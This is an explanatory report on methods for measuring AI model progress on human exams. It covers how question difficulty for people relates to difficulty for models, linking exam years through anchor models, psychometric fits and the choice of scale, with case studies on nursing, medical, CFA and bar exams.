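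In mathematics, Brazilian candidates found questions with images easier than those without, but the models rated the two kinds as about equally hard. The models were given written descriptions of the images, so a model that could see the images might do better.

More capable models aren't reliably better at estimating how hard questions are for people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tested over 20 models and found that strong performance often hindered accurate estimates, even when they told the model to imagine being a weaker student. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, found that GPT-4.1 judged the difficulty of 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test better than the newer GPT-5.4, which labelled most of them easy and was very bad at identifying the hard ones. On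 US school mathematics problems, *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found correlations between −0.14 and 0.14 when models directly guessed the percentage of pupils who would answer correctly.

Newer models have shown moderate skill at ranking medical questions by difficulty. In Xiong, Walker and Jiang's *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), Claude Opus 5's rankings had a correlation of 0.44 on the medical licensing exam and 0.49 on the physician assistant exam. The three GPT-5.6 models reached between 0.30 and 0.43. No GPT-5.6 model gave a rating above 72, although the researchers had defined the scale so that questions would spread evenly from 0 to 100.

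Xiong and colleagues also had Claude compare easy and hard questions and describe what made the hard ones harder for people. Hard questions often had a misleading clue, several defensible options, or an answer that depended on an isolated fact. In one, candidates had to identify the condition in a patient's history that ruled out a copper contraceptive coil. The answer was Wilson disease, which causes copper to build up in the body. A candidate who doesn't know this can't work it out from the case, but a model trained on a wide range of text may recall it. Claude's descriptions suggest why people and models might find different questions hard, but they are only hypotheses, and giving them to the five commercial models made those models' rankings slightly worse.

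Much higher correlations are possible in other subjects. Xiong and colleagues cite work by Razavi and Powers (2026), who had a language model rate primary school mathematics and reading questions on features chosen with the help of experts. A separate statistical model then turned those ratings into difficulty estimates, which correlated with the questions' actual difficulty at up to 0.87. Medical exams have no established list of such features.

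When human statistics are missing for a medical exam, models' estimates of difficulty may be good enough to show that a paper is far harder or easier than the last one, but not to correct a trend line. In the other medical study, which combined several models' judgements and answers, the typical error for a physician assistant question was about 1.0 in log-odds. If the errors were independent, the average for a 200-question paper would have a standard error of 1.0/√200, or 0.07, and the difference between two papers would have a standard error of 0.10. Papers A and B in the earlier equating example differed by 0.14, so the estimate could easily miss a change of that size. The errors probably aren't independent, though, since a model that underestimates the difficulty of one question about an obscure fact is likely to underestimate the others.

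### A test to run before correcting any scores

Studies disagree so much that a researcher should check each exam and each group of models separately. The check requires the percentage of people who got each question right and each model's answers to the same questions. The questions should be newer than the models, so the models can't have seen them in training.

The simplest version is a plot. Within each topic, the researcher groups the questions by the share of people who got them right, then plots the model's accuracy in each group. Here are two invented models with the same average score:

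| Share of people who got the question right | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| About 80% | 95% | 88% |
| About 60% | 87% | 86% |
| About 40% | 75% | 83% |

Model X's scores clearly fall as the questions get harder for people, so a correction based on human results is reasonable. Model Y's scores barely change, so raising them because people found an exam paper hard would mostly compensate for a difficulty that didn't affect the model.

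It is important to compare difficulty for people and models within each subject. Suppose people are worst at mathematics and a model is worst at history. A plot of all the questions together could be flat even if, within each subject, the model struggled with the same questions as people. The combined plot can also show agreement that is absent within subjects, as with the early models that did badly in mathematics and science for different reasons than people do. If the exam blueprint is stable, each subject's share of the exam hardly changes, so only agreement within subjects matters for the correction.

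A formula makes the decision more precise:

ln(model's odds) = a + s × ln(people's odds)

The number a is the model's general advantage or disadvantage in a topic, and the slope s shows how closely a question's difficulty for the model follows its difficulty for people. Any statistics program can estimate both by logistic regression on the model's right and wrong answers, with a separate a for each topic. Model X has a slope of 1 and Model Y has a slope of 0.2.

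The slope is a better guide than a correlation because luck in single answers doesn't pull it towards zero, and because it directly gives the size of the correction. Paper B was 0.14 harder than paper A for people, so it should be about s × 0.14 harder for the model, where s is the slope. For a model that scores 85% on paper B, the corrected score is 86.7% if the slope is 1, 85.7% if it is 0.4, and 85% if it is zero.

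One exam paper may not be enough to estimate the slope. If a model gets about 85% of 200 questions right, and the human log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the slope is about 0.2. A measured slope of 0.4 could then easily come from a true slope of zero or 0.8. Pooling five such papers reduces the standard error to about 0.09. Pooling several models helps less, because models tend to fail the same questions.

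The test also fails for very strong and very weak models. A model that gets 98% right makes only about four errors on 200 questions, which raises the standard error of the slope to 0.5. A weak model that guesses most of its answers will have a slope near zero, regardless of which questions it finds hard. The slope is therefore easiest to measure for models in the middle, and it may differ for stronger or weaker ones.

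Researchers can apply the full human correction if the slope is close to 1 for both older and newer models and the uncertainty is small enough to rule out a value near zero. If the slope is clearly between 0 and 1, they can scale the correction down. If it is near zero, they should leave the human results out of the trend. When the slope is too uncertain to tell these cases apart, it is more honest to show the trend both with and without the correction. If the exam body doesn't publish results for individual questions, researchers can't run this test, and it is better to measure the exam papers' difficulty with models instead of people.

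## Linking exam years through models that sat both papers

A researcher can compare the difficulty of two exam papers without any human results by giving both to the same model. If an unchanged model scores 70% on the 2024 paper and 74% on the 2025 paper, the 2025 paper was 4 points easier for it. Subtracting 4 points from a newer model's score on the 2025 paper then gives an estimate of its score on the 2024 paper. The older model is an anchor, like the questions that exam bodies repeat from one paper to the next.

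Testing specialists call this common-person linking. It is hard with people, who get tired and may learn from the first paper before they sit the second. A model can also answer every question in a large collection. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), which uses models to put groups of benchmark questions on one scale, notes that people rarely can, so links between human tests have to rely on smaller or less reliable anchors.

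### The calculation

Suppose n models sat papers A and B. In percentage points, the change in difficulty is their average gain:

d = [(B₁ − A₁) + (B₂ − A₂) + … + (Bₙ − Aₙ)] / n

If d is positive, paper B was easier. Any other model's score on B, minus d, is an estimate of its score on A.

The Rasch model shows why this works. If we treat all the items in a paper as equally difficult, a model's log-odds on the paper are its ability θ minus the paper's difficulty b. For one model on two papers,

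ln[p_B / (1 − p_B)] − ln[p_A / (1 − p_A)] = (θ − b_B) − (θ − b_A) = b_A − b_B

Comparing an anchor model's scores on both papers cancels out its ability and leaves only the difference between the papers. As with corrections based on human results, log-odds are safer than percentage points when the anchor and the newer model have very different scores.

This method works only if the anchor model stays the same, an assumption that *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) states explicitly. The study needed a long series of ability scores, but the composite index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has had three named versions since 2024 and has changed at least five more times under the same name. When the study compared the same models' scores before and after these changes, the median ratios were between 0.56 and 0.88. It therefore used the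 individual tests instead and linked them through models that had taken several. The GPT-4o of May 2024, for example, has results on 17 tests that span 2024 to 2026. If a company updates a model but keeps its name, the study counts the update as a separate model.

### A third of the rise on China's nursing exam

Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From knowledge to judgment*, tested 15 models on 9,800 multiple-choice questions for China's national nurse licensing exam, from the years 2022 to 2025. The best score rose from 47.0% to 78.8%, or 31.8 points. Ten models have scores for more than one year, and every one of them did better on the later questions:

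| Model | Gain, 2022 to 2023 | Gain, 2023 to 2024 | Gain, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | – | 3.4 | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | – | 2.4 | – |
| ERNIE 4.0 | – | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Hunyuan-Large | – | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | – | 2.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | – | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | – | – | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | – | – | 3.7 |
| Average | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

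Zhan and colleagues list these gains as trends for each model. But an unchanged model can't have learned more about nursing, so the gains suggest that the questions became easier. The study doesn't correct for this, although its scores make a correction possible. The three averages add up to 10.6 points, so easier questions may account for about a third of the 31.8-point rise. The calculation in log-odds gives almost the same share, 0.49 out of 1.43.

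Subtracting the average gains also changes when the progress seems to have happened:

| Year | Best model | Reported score | Estimated score on the 2022 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| 2023 | ERNIE 4.0 | 66.7% | 64.6% |
| 2024 | Qwen2.5 | 75.1% | 67.8% |
| 2025 | Qwen2.5 | 78.8% | 68.2% |

After the correction, most of the rise comes in the first year, and the best score hardly moves between 2024 and 2025, although Zhan and colleagues describe the improvements of 2024–2025 as the most dramatic. The best score couldn't have moved much, because Qwen2.5 was the best model both times. Seven of the eight models with 2025 scores had also answered the 2024 questions. The only newcomer was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and the test settings may have held it back because models had to answer with a single letter and within 100 tokens. So the flat end of the series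 probably reflects the choice of models more than a pause in AI progress.

The figure of 10.6 points is rough because it depends on which models we use. Between 2023 and 2024, the two Chinese models gained 7.5 points on average and the two American ones gained 2.9. If we use only the Chinese models from 2023 onwards, the total is 13.3 points, or 42% of the rise, and if we use only the American ones, it is 8.1 points, or 25%.

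The link between 2022 and 2023 is the weakest because it depends entirely on GPT-3.5. The four gains in the following year had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If gains from 2022 to 2023 would have varied as much across models, an estimate from one model has a typical error of 2.7 points, which is more than the 2.1-point gain measured with GPT-3.5.

Some of the anchors may also have changed. When a company updated a model, Zhan and colleagues used the version available at the time of each year's evaluation. They tested a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the 2023 questions and a June 2023 version on the 2024 ones, so its 3.4-point gain could partly reflect a better model. Without GPT-4, the average gain for that year would be 5.8 points. ERNIE and Hunyuan, which gained the most, may also have been updated. Llama 3.1 is the safest anchor because the researchers ran it themselves from its published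 weights. Its gain of 3.0 points is close to the average for 2024 to 2025, which makes that link fairly believable.

The questions came from official preparation materials, exam guides and practice banks, with 2,200 to 2,600 for each year, so a year's set isn't simply the paper that candidates sat. The correction is still appropriate for the scores in the study, because the models answered these questions, but it doesn't show that the real nursing exam became 10.6 points easier.

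The release dates are another problem. According to the study's abstract, models sat only exams held after their release, though the methods section has a weaker rule, that a model had to be available before the evaluation. ERNIE 4.0 and Gemini 1.0 Pro came out in the last quarter of 2023 and have scores for 2023, so the abstract's claim can be true only if that year's exam took place very late in the year. If some of the 2023 questions were in these models' training data, their 2023 scores were too high and the later questions were even easier than the table suggests.

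### When two models disagree about the same papers

Linking gives a clear answer only if the anchor models agree. *Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026) tested two models on the 2024 and 2025 written papers of China's medical licensing exam, which had 600 questions each. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 546 correct answers (91.0%) to 568 (94.7%), while ChatGPT-5.2 got 536 (89.3%) both times. Going by DeepSeek-V3.2's scores, the 2025 paper was 3.7 points easier, but ChatGPT-5.2's scores imply that it was just as hard, and the average difference of 1.8 points matches neither model's result.

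Human results suggest a third conclusion, that the later paper was harder. A Chinese exam-practice app rates each question from one to five stars based on how often its users get it right, with more stars for harder questions. The number of questions with four or five stars rose from 214 to 258. If each model had kept its 2024 success rates on easy and hard questions, the harder mix would have lowered its score by about 0.7 points. Instead, DeepSeek improved on both kinds, while ChatGPT improved on the easy questions and did slightly worse on the hard ones. The star ratings may exaggerate the difficulty of the newer questions, since users may have had less time to practise them.

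Chance could explain the disagreement. The 3.7-point difference between the two models' changes has a standard error of about 2.3 points if their answers are independent. But the results for the exam's four units, each with 150 questions, suggest something more specific:

| Unit | DeepSeek-V3.2, correct answers in 2024 and 2025 | ChatGPT-5.2, correct answers in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: basic medicine, prevention, health regulations | 135, 139 (+4) | 131, 133 (+2) |
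| 2: heart, urinary system, bones and muscles, hormones | 136, 147 (+11) | 135, 130 (−5) |
| 3: digestion, breathing and related systems | 142, 137 (−5) | 138, 130 (−8) |
| 4: women's health, children, nervous system and psychiatry | 133, 145 (+12) | 132, 143 (+11) |

The two models' results agree quite well on three of the four units. Unit 4 became about 8 points easier for DeepSeek and 7 for ChatGPT, and Unit 3 became a little harder for both. Most of the difference between the models is in Unit 2. A researcher could therefore correct the other three units separately and give a range for Unit 2, which would be more informative than one doubtful correction for the whole paper.

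It is unclear why the models' results diverged on Unit 2. Wang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek had more opportunity to learn the latest Chinese guidelines and that it handles long Chinese questions better. The first suggestion fits poorly with the models' knowledge cutoffs, which were July 2024 for DeepSeek and August 2025 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's later cutoff also means that the 2024 questions may have been in its training data, which would inflate its 2024 score and make it harder to tell if the 2025 paper was easier.

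More anchors would have helped. The researchers had earlier results for DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-4o on the 2024 paper, but R1 was no longer on DeepSeek's website when they wanted to test it on the 2025 paper. Its weights are public, so somebody could still run it. Weaker models would also help. On a 600-item paper, the standard error of a model's log-odds is about 0.08 if it scores 60% and 0.19 if it scores 95%, so small changes in difficulty are hard to measure with a model near the ceiling.

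Even a doubtful link between exam years is better than none. Plotting each DeepSeek model's score on the newest paper it sat would show an apparent gain of 2.7 points, from 92.0% for R1 in 2024 to 94.7% for V3.2 in 2025. But on the 2024 paper, which both models sat, V3.2 got six fewer questions right than R1.

### Fitting all the models and papers at once

When models have sat different combinations of papers, a researcher can estimate every model's ability and every paper's difficulty together, instead of averaging one pair of years at a time. The estimates are the values that best fit all the scores. The nursing study has 23 scores from 11 models over four years. Fitting their log-odds this way puts the total fall in difficulty at 0.53, or 37% of the rise, compared with 0.49 from the simple averages. The estimate is higher because ERNIE and Hunyuan, which answered three years' questions,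 count for more.

Not every model has to sit every paper, but a chain of shared models has to connect the papers. If we removed GPT-3.5 from the nursing data, nothing would link 2022 to the other years, and no statistical method could compare them.

The research organisation Epoch AI has done this on a large scale with AI benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the equation

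score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α differs between benchmarks and shows how quickly scores rise as models improve. If a model is 1 unit above a benchmark's difficulty, it scores 73% when the slope is 1 and 88% when the slope is 2. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks tends to have a low slope, because models gain points on it gradually. With a slope of 1, the equation is the Rasch formula with a whole test in place of a single item.

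They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, since these did little to connect the tests. They also had to fix the scale, because adding 1 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores, and neither does doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty. So they set the difficulty of one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

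On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This result doesn't seem to depend much on any one test, because the median was 0.54 when the researchers repeated the calculation 100 times with benchmarks dropped at random. It also doesn't seem to depend much on the exact shape of the curve, because a straight line with cutoffs at 0% and 100% fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve.

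The same equation would work for an exam series, with a separate difficulty for each year's paper. Papers written to the same blueprint probably have similar slopes, so a researcher with results from only a few models could estimate one slope for all the papers.

The equation's main weakness is that it gives each model a single capability. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software faults, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. This is the same kind of disagreement as the one over Unit 2 of the medical exam. If an exam body adds more image questions, the fit will give the new paper a single difficulty that is too high for some models and too low for others.

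Ho and colleagues also suspect they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because so few models do well on them. Old exam papers have the opposite problem, since almost every new model scores near the ceiling. Many of the benchmark scores came from outside sources that tested models in different ways, and where a model had several scores on one test, the researchers took the highest. To look for signs that companies had trained for particular tests, the researchers compared benchmarks that companies report results on with benchmarks that they don't. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks companies report, which is less than three months of progress at the usual rate and could easily be chance.

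Linking also raises the question of how much each test should count. Public leaderboards often rank models by a plain average of their scores. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, argues that this wrongly treats all questions as equally difficult and equally useful for telling models apart. The alternative is to estimate an underlying ability θ from each model's average score U on each test:

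ln[U / (1 − U)] = μ + λθ + ω

Here μ is how easy the test is, λ is how strongly its scores respond to ability, and ω is the part of the score that ability doesn't explain. Apart from ω, this is the Epoch AI equation in another form, with λ in place of α and μ in place of −αD. A test with a low λ or a lot of unexplained variation has less influence on the estimate.

Federiakin applied the method to 3,792 models on six benchmarks and to 1,543 models on six others. Every model in each group had scores on all six benchmarks. Most exam studies have many missing scores and only ten or twenty models. With so little data, estimating a separate λ for each paper would be little better than guessing, so it is usually wiser to use the same λ for all the papers.

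Medicine has enough published exam results to try something similar across countries. Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, collected 120 evaluations from 41 studies. GPT-4 holds the collection together: it appears in 45 of the evaluations, and studies compared it directly with 11 other models. The researchers fitted a meta-regression, which here predicts a score by starting from GPT-4's average on the US exam and adding one number for the model and another for the exam:

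| Starting point or adjustment | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 on the US exam | 83.2 |
| GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 | −24.3 |
| GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 | +9.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 instead of GPT-4 | +12.7 |
| Chinese exam instead of the US one | −7.7 |
| German exam instead of the US one | +7.1 |
| Peruvian exam instead of the US one | +7.5 |

For GPT-4o on the Chinese exam, this predicts 83.2 + 9.1 − 7.7, or 84.6%. Wang and colleagues report that it actually scored 87.2% on the 2024 paper, so the prediction is reasonable. But for DeepSeek-R1 on the Peruvian exam, the prediction from the table is 103.4%. Fitting log-odds instead would rule out impossible scores like this.

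In Kasagga and colleagues' meta-regression, model and exam together explained 89% of the variation between evaluations, but about 88% of the remaining variation was beyond what chance would produce. Prompts and the choice of questions probably account for some of it. The exam year may too, but the meta-regression leaves it out. It treats every year's Chinese paper as equally hard, so it can't correct a series of scores over time. Adding a difficulty estimate for each paper would solve this, provided that enough models had sat more than one of them. The meta-regression also can't show whether the Chinese exam is hard for models because of its medicine or its language, since nearly every evaluation on that exam was in Chinese.

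### Using models to check whether an exam has become harder

An exam body could also use this method to check whether its papers are getting harder or easier, by running the same old models on each year's paper and comparing their scores. Jassem and colleagues, for example, took models' steady scores on Poland's trade exams as a sign that the closed questions had stayed about equally hard.

The most encouraging evidence comes from programming courses at Peking University. In *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had ten models take an eight-problem final exam at the same time as 120 students. Software ran each program and reported whether it worked, and the models could make a limited number of corrections. Problems that more models solved also tended to be solved by more students (rank correlation 0.87).

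The models' results were a much worse guide to how many students would solve each problem. All ten models solved five of the eight problems, although the students' pass rates on those five ranged from 25% to 96%. Nine models solved a problem that only 1.7% of students solved. The researchers got slightly better agreement by also counting how many attempts a model needed and how close its program came to the time limit. The eight problems are also an easy test for any measure of difficulty, because they range from basic to nearly impossible, while real papers from successive years differ much less.

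They then tried a cheaper method, in which one model read each problem with its solution and rated the difficulty from 1 to 5. On 26 problems from four exams by the same teacher between 2024 and 2026, the ratings had a rank correlation of −0.83 with students' pass rates, so students tended to do worse on problems with higher ratings. On 106 problems from an introductory course, going back to 2008, the correlation was −0.55. Across the 16 whole exams from that course, there was almost no relationship.

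Yan and colleagues attribute this to changes in who took the course. If they are right, the ratings may have been fine and the pass rates a poor measure of difficulty. The ratings were also somewhat unstable. Thirteen problems appeared in the data more than once with identical text, and the model's ratings for five of them differed by one level.

A mismatch between a model's difficulty ratings and students' results can be useful. One class's exam consisted entirely of problems from a practice website, information the rating model didn't have. If a model rates a problem as difficult but most students solve it, an exam body could check whether they had practised it beforehand.

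In Vietnam's school-leaving exams, models agreed with one another about which papers were hard, but they didn't agree with candidates. Nguyen and colleagues found that seven of the 11 subjects became harder for candidates between 2025 and 2026, and a ministry couldn't safely have learned this from the models. For a researcher who wants to correct models' scores, however, only the agreement between models matters.

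Models used to link exam years shouldn't score too close to full marks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each got full marks on eight of the 18 Vietnamese papers, so neither model's score on those papers could rise if next year's versions were easier. A few archived open-weight models that score between about 40% and 80% would be much more sensitive to changes in difficulty.

The anchor models will also go out of date. A model archived in 2024 has not been trained on later tax rates or drug guidelines, so it will lose marks on a 2028 exam even if the questions are no harder for an up-to-date candidate. A researcher who mistook this drop for a sign of a harder paper would adjust the new models' scores upwards and exaggerate their progress. Leaving questions about recent changes out of the link avoids most of this error. The researcher can also replace the anchors gradually, adding a newer open-weight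 model every year or two and running it alongside the old ones on several papers before retiring the oldest.

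## Choosing a scale and drawing the trend line

Once a researcher has linked the papers, the scores refer to the same level of difficulty and can be plotted against time. The horizontal axis should show each model's release date, not its test date. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, for example, dates from December 2025 but includes new tests of a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and those scores belong in 2023. The vertical axis is harder to choose, because the same scores can look like slowing progress, steady progress or a sudden jump depending on the scale.

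### One record on four scales

Suppose we give the best model of each year the same unseen exam. The pass mark is 70%, and human candidates average 75% with a standard deviation of 8 points.

| Year | Score | Log-odds | Result | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.00 | Fail | Below 1st |
| 2 | 68% | 0.75 | Fail | 19th |
| 3 | 82% | 1.50 | Pass | 80th |
| 4 | 90% | 2.25 | Pass | 97th |
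| 5 | 95% | 3.00 | Pass | 99th |

The yearly gain shrinks from 18 to 5 percentage points, so progress seems to be slowing, but in log-odds the gain is 0.75 every year. If results are recorded only as pass or fail, all the progress appears as a single jump in year 3. Percentiles also show most of the progress in that year, because that is when the models overtook most of the candidates.

A rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41 in log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75. The second rise is larger in log-odds because it removes half of a model's mistakes, while the first removes only a fifth. Percentage points are the natural choice for measuring how many more questions models can answer. Log-odds are better for judging whether the pace has changed, because a score can't keep rising by the same number of points as it approaches 100%.

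Progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, slowed on either scale, but the slowdown looks much worse in percentage points than in log-odds. Kaliaperumal gives scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in May 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. From the first interval to the second, the pace fell from 15 percentage points a year to 3, a drop of about 80%. In log-odds, it fell from 0.74 a year to 0.32, a drop of a little over half.

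Log-odds also have a drawback, because single answers move them too much when scores are near 0% or 100%. On a 600-item exam, one extra correct answer raises a model's log-odds by 0.007 if it gets half the items right, but by 0.18 if it gets 99% right. A single lucky guess or faulty question can therefore visibly bend the top of the trend line.

At the bottom, the trouble is guessing. A model that knows nothing still gets about 25% on questions with four options, so the score needs adjusting before it goes into the formula. If g is the chance of guessing correctly, the adjusted score is

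(p − g) / (1 − g)

This becomes 0 for a pure guesser and stays at 1 for a perfect score. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave several OpenAI models the same practice version of the US bar exam's multiple-choice part. An early GPT-3 model scored 34.2%, a GPT-3.5 model 45.1% and GPT-4 75.7%. In plain log-odds, the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is almost three times as large as the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 (1.33 against 0.46). After the adjustment it is less than twice as large (1.74 against 0.96), because guessing alone would have earned much of the GPT-3 model's 34.2%. The adjustment is only approximate because it assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly, and models can often rule out an option or two.

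A scaled score is a good axis if it comes from the exam body's own conversion table for that exam paper, because that table corrects for the paper's difficulty. Researchers often have to borrow a table from elsewhere. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez put GPT-4's answers on the official scale by multiplying the number of correct answers by 190/200 and looking up the result in a chart from a test-preparation company. The converted score is in the right units, but it isn't corrected for the difficulty of the practice exam that GPT-4 sat.

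For most purposes, it makes sense to fit the trend in log-odds and show the same points as percentages beside it. Pass marks and percentiles are much riskier scales, as two well-known records show.

### The CFA exams, from failing to passing

The CFA exams for financial analysts have three levels. In 2023, researchers gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 mock exams for the first two. ChatGPT failed both, while GPT-4 passed Level I and was borderline at Level II. In 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus passed both levels, and in 2025 another group reported that several reasoning models had passed Level III. Then *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* tested nine models on 980 mock questions covering all three levels, and seven passed every level.

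Told this way, models went from failing to mastering the exams in under three years. The scores behind the verdicts show a smoother rise. These are the results of four OpenAI models on the same questions, when the prompt told them to reason step by step:

| Model version | Level I (pass: 70%) | Level II (pass: 60%) | Level III (pass: 63%) | Levels passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 64.4% | 48.3% | 48.4% | 0 |
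| GPT-4, June 2023 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 62.0% | 2 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 90.6% | 73.9% | 67.8% | 3 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 73.4% | 3 |

GPT-4 failed Level III by one point and GPT-4o passed it by about five, so a modest gain appears as a change from fail to pass. The number of passes doesn't change between GPT-4o and GPT-5, although the Level II score rose by nearly 19 points, the largest rise in the second half of the table.

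Measuring progress by whether a model passes exaggerates gains near the pass mark and hides them elsewhere. On a 300-item exam with a pass mark of 60%, a model with a 58% chance of answering each item correctly will pass about 24% of the time, and one with a 62% chance will pass about 76% of the time. An improvement from 72% to 76% barely changes the pass rate, because both models nearly always pass.

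Scores on medical exams rose by a similar amount between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, GPT-3.5 averaged 58% on three German licensing papers with a 60% threshold and passed one of them, with 61%. GPT-4 averaged 85%, a gain of 27 points, and passed all three. *Evaluating the competency of ChatGPT in MRCP Part 1* reviews UK exams for qualified doctors. GPT-3.5 failed eight out of nine, but fell short by only 5 points on average. GPT-4 improved by 20 points and passed nine out of eleven. Both gains were large, but GPT-3.5 was already much closer to passing than its number of failures suggests.

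The wording of the prompt can also determine whether a model passes. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* describes GPT-4 as failing Level II in 2023 but lists it as passing in a summary table. The two descriptions differ because GPT-4 scored 57.4% in 2023 when it answered directly and 61.4% when it reasoned first, and the assumed pass mark falls between those scores.

The CFA studies also used different mock exams. The 2023 and 2024 studies used mocks from AnalystPrep, a commercial provider. The December 2025 study used official practice packs for the first two levels and newer AnalystPrep papers for the third. The CFA Institute had changed its curriculum in the meantime, and the share of Level I questions that needed a calculation fell from 42.4% in the 2023 study to 22.0% in the 2025 study.

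The newer study retested old models, so we can use their scores to link the two studies. When GPT-4 answered Level I questions directly, it scored 73.2% on the 2023 mocks and 73.3% on the new ones, which suggests that the two sets were about equally hard. With step-by-step reasoning, it scored 74.0% on the 2023 mocks and 80.9% on the new ones. The new questions may have been easier to answer with step-by-step reasoning, or the newer study may have used a better version of GPT-4, so anyone joining the two studies should allow for a shift of up to 7 points at Level I.

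The shift at Level III is larger. In 2024, GPT-4o averaged about 55% on the multiple-choice and written answers and failed. In the newer study, it averaged 67.8% and passed. The newer study attributes the increase to different mock exams and a later version of the model. It also used a language model, o4-mini, to grade the written answers, and acknowledges that such graders tend to favour long ones. A chart of passes by year would show a breakthrough at Level III, even though both results are for a model called GPT-4o.

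The real pass marks are secret and depend on how hard each set of questions is. The 70% and 60% are estimates from a forum, which Yao and colleagues also used, along with a minimum for each topic. The 63% for Level III comes from a website for candidates.

These assumptions can reverse the results. The December 2025 study set no minimum score for individual topics at Level III, but Yao and colleagues required at least 50% in each. On the 12 multiple-choice questions about measuring investment performance, GPT-5 got three right and Gemini 3.0 Pro got four. If we apply the 50% rule to the December study's topics, both fail the multiple-choice part of Level III, as do DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, while the older GPT-4o passes. A rule based on 12 questions is a poor way to rank models, but it is no more arbitrary than the rule behind the headline result.

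### The bar exam and the top 10%

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had not only passed a mock bar exam but ranked in roughly the "top 10%" of candidates. OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400, while Katz and colleagues, who ran the test, reported 297. Most states require 270 or less to pass. Half the marks came from 200 multiple-choice questions, on which GPT-4 scored almost 8 points above the human average of 68.0%. The other half came from six essays and two longer writing tasks, on which it averaged 4.2 out of 6.

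OpenAI didn't explain how it had calculated the percentile, and NCBE, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles for it. Martínez traced the likely source to a footnote in an early draft of Katz and colleagues' study, which had used a chart "generally available online". The best-known charts came from Illinois, whose exam was similar. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

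February candidates are an unusual group, though. Most law graduates sit the exam in July, and many who fail try again in February. In Illinois, 426 of the February 2021 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), 68% of candidates passed the state's latest July exam, compared with 43% in February.

Martínez compared GPT-4's reported score with three other groups:

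| Group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from Illinois charts. The last two are estimates, because nobody publishes the full distribution for first-time candidates. Martínez took their average multiple-choice score (143.8 out of 200) from NCBE and assumed that the written half had the same average and that the scores follow a bell curve. He worked out the spread of total scores from New York's pass rate.

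His abstract gives the 48th percentile for candidates who passed, but his results give the 45th, and a calculation supports the lower figure. Of 100 first-time candidates, about 31 score below 270 and fail, and about 62 score below GPT-4. So 31 of the 69 who pass score below GPT-4, which is 45%. The 48th percentile is his estimate for a score of 300.

Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile when Reuters asked them about it, and called it conservative. They said that they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the pandemic, which may have set back law students' learning. If later candidates were weaker, GPT-4 would indeed rank higher among them. But this doesn't answer the main objection, since a February group would still contain far more people who had already failed than a July group. OpenAI didn't respond to Reuters or, a year later, to the reporter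 of Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI’s GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?*

Martínez also doubted the score for the written half. Official graders follow a detailed marking guide, train for the task, and practise on a shared set of 30 essays until they agree. Katz and colleagues' graders were lawyers without this training. They compared GPT-4's answers with good answers from Maryland candidates, but the exact marks for those answers had not been published. Independent lawyers who graded samples without knowing their origin gave the same marks or higher, but they had no official marking guide either. If the written score was 9 points too high, GPT-4's total would drop to 289. It would still pass comfortably, but fall from the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates to about the 52nd.

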